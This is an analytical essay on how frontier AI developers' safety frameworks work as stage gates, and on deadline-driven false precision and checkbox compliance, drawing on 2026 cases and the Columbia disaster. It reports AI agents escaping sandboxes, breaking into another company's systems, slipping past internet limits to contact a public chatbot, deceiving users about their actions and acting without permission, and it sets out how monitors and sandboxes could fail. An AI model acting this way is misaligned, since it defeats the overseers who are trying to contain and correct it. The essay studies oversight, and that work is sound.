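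The people who decide at a gate may also have a stake in the project they are judging. A manager whose bonus rises with sales has a reason to approve a release, and an AI company reviewing its own model has a similar conflict of interest. But an outsider with no power over the project can only give advice. SPICE combined independence with power over the project reasonably well, because an outside panel judged the test while the funder controlled the money. Hunt said the team could not spend the money until EPSRC approved.

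A gate is much less able to stop a project if work on the next phase continues during a hold. Suppose finishing a project will cost another €6 million and its managers expect it to earn €5 million, so they should stop. If the team spends €4 million of that during the hold, finishing will cost only €2 million more and will look profitable, although nobody has learned anything new about the product. To prevent this, the deciders can freeze the next phase's budget and allow spending only on the work needed to answer their questions.

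## Gates at the frontier AI developers

Frontier developers' safety frameworks work as stage gates for AI models, and most of the people who make the gate decisions work for the model's developer. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

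If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to put certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, for some abilities, before developing it further. Managers therefore have to judge both the model's abilities and the safeguards. If testers recognise 80 per cent of the models that have crossed a threshold, and reviewers reject 80 per cent of inadequate safeguards, the gate stops only 64 per cent of the dangerous models with inadequate safeguards.

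### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at its High level needs safeguards before release, and one at its Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, with alert thresholds that warn when a model is approaching them. Its internal councils then approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early company policies it compared all set conditions for halting development and said the companies intended to explore outside oversight.

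| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated AI research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Alert thresholds for critical capability levels |
| Evidence | Tests, and a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests and expert assessments | Tests, then a response plan |
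| Decider | The company, with approval by its board and trust in some cases | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal safety councils |
| Outside review | A yearly check of procedures, and review of a Risk Report in narrow cases | Pilot assessments, on terms agreed with the company | An intention to explore it |
| Can the answer be "stop"? | Yes, but the company no longer promises it | Yes, if safeguards fall short | Yes, if safeguards fall short |

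Competition can weaken these gates. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Anthropic can justify going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk other companies have already created. If five companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, each can call its own share small, but together they add five points.

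### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language. The company still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that would stop a state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry.

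The old pledge already had an exception, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic still started from strong future safeguards under that policy and could weaken them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

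Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. It found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and they take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

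Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judges that its own highest security standard is impossible to meet at present and will probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, the American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety rules. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

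Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they prefer openness about this to a promise that the company would not keep. They also value the new roadmap of safety goals and the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why it decided to proceed. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators, and they expect much less reaction if Anthropic admits a high risk in a report. They would have liked more firm commitments, such as board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a set level of capability.

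Their case for honesty is persuasive, but a Risk Report is a weaker check than a gate, because Anthropic can publish one that calls the industry-wide risk unacceptable and still go ahead. If Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with other developers' risks, there is a gate, because its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the report.

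The new version also removed an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic had promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The threshold is now a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. At that point, Anthropic only recommends that the industry make such a case.

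Anthropic can still choose to delay training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work at least five times between July and September.

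| What OpenAI stopped | Criterion | Did it exist beforehand? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure during use | No, its tests had missed them | OpenAI |
| Some training, for two weeks after an escape | New security and monitoring standards | No, OpenAI set them afterwards | OpenAI |
| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | The Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Yes | OpenAI's leadership, under the framework |
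| Training and tool use by its most capable models, for 11 days | A failed assumption in a safety case | Yes, but the conditions for restarting came later | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse honesty and respect for limits than its predecessor | OpenAI cited no limit set in advance | OpenAI |

The Astra case is the best evidence that a framework can work as a gate. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

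OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra broke out of the protected part of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, the company said Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after its first warning. The standard was much vaguer than the threshold: the safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would still have an 83 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI has other defences, such as filters and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's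 most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it also limited access to those tools. These defences may well have been enough, but the framework set no number that would have let an outsider check.

OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

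OpenAI staff could have stopped the July test earlier, but they misjudged the evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), those on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A month before that, an internal team had seen one agent using an improvised message board and others going online without permission. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

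A similar problem had come up during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the normal use of a gate, because it came after internal tests and before any public harm. According to The Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. It also pushed ahead without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for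 users. Safety and commercial interest both favored holding the model back, so the case shows little about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. In mid-November OpenAI still cited the model as one it was holding back, although it had said it hoped to train later models from the same base.

### Moving the gate to before training

A gate before release would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents were still being tested. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for applying this idea to training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model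 inside or outside the company.

In a safety case for training, developers have to argue that the training will not teach the model to misbehave. They would check the tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating, and penalise models that found them. They would also track whether the model recognises tests, and block the run if this recognition exceeded set limits. The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide its intentions.

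The case must also show that a model that misbehaves anyway could not escape its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Teams would test the sandboxes by attacking them with partly trained versions of frontier models, so that the attackers' skill keeps pace with the model's. Finally, developers must show that monitors would notice an escape attempt in time. They would store agents' records where nobody could alter them and use an alarm that automatically pauses the run.

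Suppose a model tries to escape in one of every 1,000 tasks, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and monitors miss 10 per cent of the successful ones. If the failures are independent, a million tasks lead to about two unnoticed escapes. If the monitors don't cover the only way out, all of the roughly 20 successful escapes go unnoticed. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how the sandboxes and monitors fail together as well as how often each one fails.

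OpenAI was already using a safety case when an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. The case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Because the company had written down its assumptions, it could see at once that its safety argument no longer held.

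The alarm worked less well. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

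In Mowshowitz's summary, the guidelines also name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and staff would write down beforehand how the run might go wrong. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff as approvers, so that the power to refuse was not confined to one level of management. He doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

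OpenAI has since described a wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The system divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that the model is aligned, and more on alignment and controls as the model gains access to the outside world. The internal safety group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement is not guaranteed.

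Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which developers could track during training. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

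### Outside assessors and the law

In September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, which followed on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

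The fourth, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to check four claims:

- training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers
- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A safety case might rely on any of these claims, so the work could expose a bad argument even though OpenAI still makes the decision. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

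Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says the access falls well short of an employee's. For example, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI restricts whom they may talk to. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over sharing information during outside safety work, which may affect their view but could also make current staff more cautious with the assessors.

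OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks it therefore faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

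Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a legal duty rather than a company's choice, but it creates a gate only if a bad audit can delay a release or a training run. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Outsiders can compare what a company does with what it published, but the company still chooses most of what it promises.

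### Gates or discretion after the fact

Defenders of company gates can point out that OpenAI delayed its most capable models and accepted monitoring that it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The September pause also uncovered flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says its own agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. It fixed the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

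The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

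David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, thinks the problem is the company's culture. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he criticized the habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

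The events of 2026 support Robinson more than the company. OpenAI applied a previously published capability threshold in only one of the five cases, and even then it judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. In three others, it acted after a model had misbehaved in use or escaped its restrictions. OpenAI's willingness to stop was still valuable and prevented at least one release after unfavorable results in its own tests. But that willingness depends on the people in charge and on what they would lose by stopping.

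The two general pauses in training lasted 14 and 11 days. Nobody has seen whether a frontier developer would wait a year for a safeguard while a rival kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic dropped its pledge largely because it did not want to be in that position. A plan that depends on a company stopping for that long should include a separate milestone for an outside body with the legal power to refuse permission.

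## False precision and checkbox compliance when milestones become deadlines

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it began publishing safety goals with target dates. Target dates can get people to finish work they would otherwise put off, but they can also lead to false precision and checkbox compliance. False precision means stating a date or a readiness level more exactly than the evidence allows, such as giving "1 March 2028" for a research result that might take two to twenty years. Checkbox compliance means meeting the wording of a milestone without achieving its purpose, as when a company appoints a head of safety but gives her no staff.

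### How deadlines cause both failures

A manager who says a job will take "between 12 and 30 months" may look unprepared next to one who says "18 months", and is less likely to get the money. The Polaris managers used PERT's exact-looking schedules to impress outsiders. A funder who pays only for technologies at readiness level 6 gives applicants a similar reason to round up their readiness level.

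Dates can be too early even if everyone is honest. Suppose a job takes 20 months, and three teams independently estimate its duration. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of five months. If the manager hires the team with the shortest estimate, the promised duration will be about 16 months on average.

Checkbox compliance happens when people can check the date more easily than the quality of the work. Suppose a thorough audit would find 80 of a system's 100 faults but has an even chance of finishing on time, while a quick audit would find 30 and has a 95 per cent chance. A manager who gets blamed only for lateness will choose the quick audit. But the thorough audit would find more faults by the deadline on average (40 against about 29), and would still find all 80 if it finished late.

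False precision often leads to checkbox compliance. When a team has set too exact a date and is running late, the easiest way to keep the date is to change what counts as finished.

Admitting the delay is usually better, though it can have drawbacks. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of model tests three days after its own three-month limit because its teams were improving the tests. It then extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The three days probably did no harm, but the longer interval lets models improve more between tests. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

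### Anthropic's case for dates

Anthropic (2026) publishes its dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It wants the goals to act as a "forcing function", a public target that makes departments with different managers and priorities work together, and it hopes other developers will learn from them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but says the company will grade its progress openly.

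Anthropic's best example is its protection against people who want help with biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply in every product, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Any of these groups could have put the work off. A published requirement gave them a reason not to, though nobody can know how much they would have done without it.

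Supporters of the policy's third version, which introduced the roadmap, argue that the older requirements distorted safety work. The company had based those requirements on what would make the risk low, without considering what it could achieve in time. Security that could stop state-backed thieves might take years to build, while the models that required it might arrive within two. Staff could pursue solutions that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon. The requirements also focused attention on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, perhaps drawing it away from many ordinary security weaknesses. In this view, a good target is ambitious but achievable, and remains worth reaching if circumstances change.

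The argument is persuasive about impossible targets, but a company that sets only achievable goals can also choose easy ones, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The roadmap is therefore a good test of whether dates help when missing them has few consequences.

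### What happened to the roadmap's goals

Anthropic logs changes to the roadmap and keeps the original wording of closed goals in an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). The log has 12 entries, the latest dated 19 October 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Entry | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Anthropic starts "moonshot" security projects | Met |
| 2 April | It completes a report on how long to keep customers' data | Met |
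| 5 May | It decides not to set a follow-up goal on data | Retired |
| 5 May | First phase of one moonshot goes from 15 May to 30 September | Moved |
| 8 July | It counts its Advanced AI Framework as the promised policy proposals | Met |
| 10 July | It changes when it must update Claude's public constitution | Redefined |
| 29 July | It corrects a mistyped date | None of the four |
| 19 October | It reports on both moonshots and renames one | Met, partly redefined |
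| 19 October | It adds two areas to a broad security upgrade | Redefined |
| 19 October | Automated attacks on its filters outperform people's attacks | Met |
| 19 October | It withdraws its alignment goal | Retired |
| 19 October | It adds two policy goals | None of the four |

Five entries record goals as met in eight months, but some of those goals required much less than others.

The first moonshot goal required Anthropic only to choose and start one to three unconventional projects for protecting the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had been highly confident of meeting the goal, and it chose two projects and counted the goal as met. The data goal required only an internal report, which Anthropic finished on 29 March, three days early. It then decided that other internal processes would move the work forward well enough without a new dated goal.

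One of the moonshots was a small-scale model of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. Its first phase was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. The company said its staff would improve safety more by working on the broad security upgrade, and that it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The archive now gives the completion date as 30 September, which meets the new deadline but is 138 days after the original one.

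The delay may have been a good decision. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and an inventory, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on physical security, which the original project included but did not explicitly assign to the first phase. Its public update also gives no cost or time estimates. Anthropic's claim to have "broadly achieved" the goal is reasonable for the first phase but not for the whole project.

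The other moonshot, "provable inference", was a way to sign a model's outputs so that they could be traced to a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly changed the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems, and signing its internal traffic has already exposed one harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could provide enough assurance. The change may be sensible, since the purpose is to detect tampering by any method that works. But proof is a stricter standard than verification, and Anthropic changed the name in the same entry that declared success. An outsider can't tell from the update which standard the prototype would meet.

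The red-teaming goal was much better. Anthropic wanted an internal method for getting past its filters that was at least as good as its bug bounty participants combined, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. It built an automated system and compared it with human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of filter. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

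The 24 comparisons are not independent, because each question appears three times. But even if only the eight questions count, a system no better than the people would beat them on all eight only once in 256 trials. The result is strong evidence for a narrow claim. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the reported comparison covers filters for biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones. The comparison doesn't show how the system compares with state attackers, whom Anthropic eventually hopes to stay ahead of. The filters become safer only if Anthropic fixes the weaknesses the system finds.

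The alignment goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later. It had several parts:

- Anthropic kept the public constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, up to date.
- It tested models against the constitution and used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in those tests.
- It challenged its own alignment arguments by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended.
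- It checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

A strict grader would probably have called this goal partly met. "Retired" is accurate, but anyone who reads only the status won't learn about either the success or the shortfall. Anthropic fell short on one of the parts of the assessments that didn't use interpretability, even though it had stated high confidence in those parts and only moderate confidence in the parts that did.

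Stopping the data check may have been reasonable, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the data were clean. If Anthropic had planted 20 conflicting examples in the sample and the check had found 19 of them, finding no others would have been much stronger evidence. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal. Anthropic says only that it will publish more of its thinking and keep updating the constitution.

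Anthropic had already loosened the rule for those updates in July, in a change it called a clarification. It used to have 90 days from a relevant internal change to publish a new version, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. If training and testing take four months, the public could wait seven months instead of three.

By 15 December 2026, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Allowing either is honest about the company's uncertainty, but it means Anthropic can miss the January goal only by publishing neither on time.

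*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined legislation that covers both subjects. Anthropic might count the essay towards these goals, but its log has no such entry. A grader assessing the December goal should look for the topics Anthropic promised to cover, including how evaluators get funding and access and how governments would protect evaluators' independence.

The dates also need to fit the danger they address. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security upgrade isn't due until 1 July 2027, so Anthropic could finish it on time and still be months too late to protect those models. Anthropic would also meet this goal by making "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list that the public can't see in full. If the list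 has 50 items and the company completes 40, attackers could still exploit the weaknesses that the other ten were meant to fix.

### Promises met by publishing a document

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised that by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Four more companies joined later. METR compared the policies available in March 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each contained.

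| Test | Companies |
|---|---|
| Made the promise | 20 |
| Had published a policy | 12 |
| Set capability thresholds | 9 |
| Set thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |
| Included all nine elements | 5 |

The completion rate is therefore 60 per cent if publishing is enough and 30 per cent if a policy must also specify what would make the company stop. The second test is closer to the purpose, because the companies had promised to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. The only element all 12 policies shared was a provision for updates. xAI's policy was still a draft and described tests that the company "could" use.

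METR's list is an imperfect measure of quality. METR drew its elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to do well. A policy can also include an element but address it poorly. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, but METR did not include them among the 12. The deadline probably still did some good, since METR's August 2024 comparison had covered only three policies. The deadline gave companies a reason to write something down, which let outsiders see what was missing.

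Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had a much higher completion rate. It gave agencies AI tasks with deadlines, many within 90, 180 or 270 days. A year later, the White House said that agencies had completed all of the 100-plus tasks due by then on schedule. These were mostly reports, guidance, plans and appointments, which agencies could deliver by themselves, and the White House was judging its own administration.

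President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Published technical guidance remained available, and later instructions to federal agencies kept some practices, such as having a chief AI officer. But the order's reporting requirement for companies training the largest models ended. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

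The deadlines did not cause the repeal, and they may be why there was so much work to keep after it. But a planner who counted completed tasks would have recorded complete success in October 2024, three months before the order ended. A milestone such as "companies still report large training runs two years from now" would have drawn attention to the missing legal foundation. Agencies could not have met that milestone alone, because Congress would probably have had to pass a law to make the reporting requirement last.

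### The launch date at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined NASA's organisation as well as the physical cause, and included schedule pressure in its account of the accident.

NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. The station was far over budget, and NASA's leaders wanted to show the White House and Congress that the agency could keep its promises. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the launch in seconds. The board found that the schedule had no margin for unforeseen problems and that four flights planned for the last five months would have required an effort comparable to the one just before the Challenger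 accident of 1986.

In October 2002, foam had come off another shuttle's tank and hit a booster. Managers asked engineers to find the cause but did not classify the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a more formal resolution. Two more shuttles flew before the engineers solved the problem, and the second was Columbia. The board concluded that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the October strike. During Columbia's flight, managers worried about how the foam strike on Columbia might affect the launch schedule.

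The exact date was false precision, because nobody could know that so many flights would go smoothly. The lighter classification resembles checkbox compliance, since NASA followed its procedure for foam losses in a way that let launches continue. The board's wording is cautious, however, and it also blamed NASA's safety culture, its budget and years of flights that had survived foam strikes. A looser schedule might not have saved Columbia if managers already believed foam was harmless.

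The board called deadlines an important management tool and recommended that NASA regularly evaluate them, so that managers would recognise and understand any extra risk they took to meet the schedule. An AI developer could do the same at each gate by asking what it would test if the release date were three months later.

### Remedies and what they cost

Planners can replace a single date with a range or a set of probabilities, such as a 50 per cent chance by January and 90 per cent by July. Outsiders can then compare forecasts with results over many goals. A company that is 80 per cent sure of each goal should expect to miss about one in five. If it keeps meeting every goal, its goals are probably easier than it claims. Anthropic's "moderate confidence" doesn't allow this check, because readers don't know what percentage it means.

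People may treat the last date in a range as the deadline. A team that could finish in January has less reason to hurry if its manager has already accepted July. One solution is to set the team an early working date and publish the range separately. But staff will ignore a working date if they expect it to be postponed, as some companies did with the EU AI Act's deadlines.

A date can also depend on a condition. When Anthropic postponed training its next model until January, it said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This reduces the pressure to declare the work finished. It also makes the start of training harder to plan, and leaves a lot to the company's judgement unless it says in advance what would satisfy it.

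Criteria based on outcomes make checkbox compliance harder. Anthropic's data goal, for example, could have been to keep enough records to investigate 95 per cent of serious misuse cases, rather than to write a report. But measuring outcomes takes time and money. The bug bounties in the red-teaming comparison ran for almost five months. Some outcomes also depend on other people. If Anthropic made its policy goal "a government adopts our proposal", it could write an excellent proposal and still fail because of an election. Planners can record the document and its effect as separate milestones and hold the company responsible only for the first.

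An outside grader would have no reason to flatter Anthropic if it did not depend on the company for money or access. Anthropic grades its own goals, and its yearly outside review covers only procedures. Extending outside review to the goals would be simple, because the company's Risk Reports must cover missed goals and changes to the roadmap, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any part of those reports.

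CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The company has to trust outsiders with its secrets, and the two sides may argue over what counts as a secret. Experts doubt that evaluators are independent when developers choose them. A government or an industry body could assign the evaluators instead, but it would need enough qualified people to choose from.

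A public log of changes takes little work to keep, and Anthropic's is good enough for outsiders to find most of its weaknesses. The main drawback is embarrassment, which can lead a company to keep a bad goal rather than explain a change. Anthropic could update its log more promptly. Five of the 12 entries appeared on 19 October, although one alignment and two security deadlines had passed by 1 October and the company had finished the red-teaming work on 6 October. If it had to log each result within a week, readers would not have to wonder whether a missing entry meant a missed goal.

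Companies also need a rule for retiring goals. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but outsiders can't check a company's motives. A stricter rule would require companies to grade every part of a goal against its original wording before closing it, and to name a replacement or explain why there is none. Under this rule, the alignment goal would have ended as "partly met", with the data check and the limited red-teaming listed as unfinished.

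Under the rule, staff would spend some effort on goals that no longer matter. If a company learned in March that a planned safeguard was useless, making staff finish it by October would be wasteful. The company could retire such a goal early if someone outside the responsible team agreed and the company recorded the reason in the log. After the due date, it should have to publish the grade before retiring the goal.
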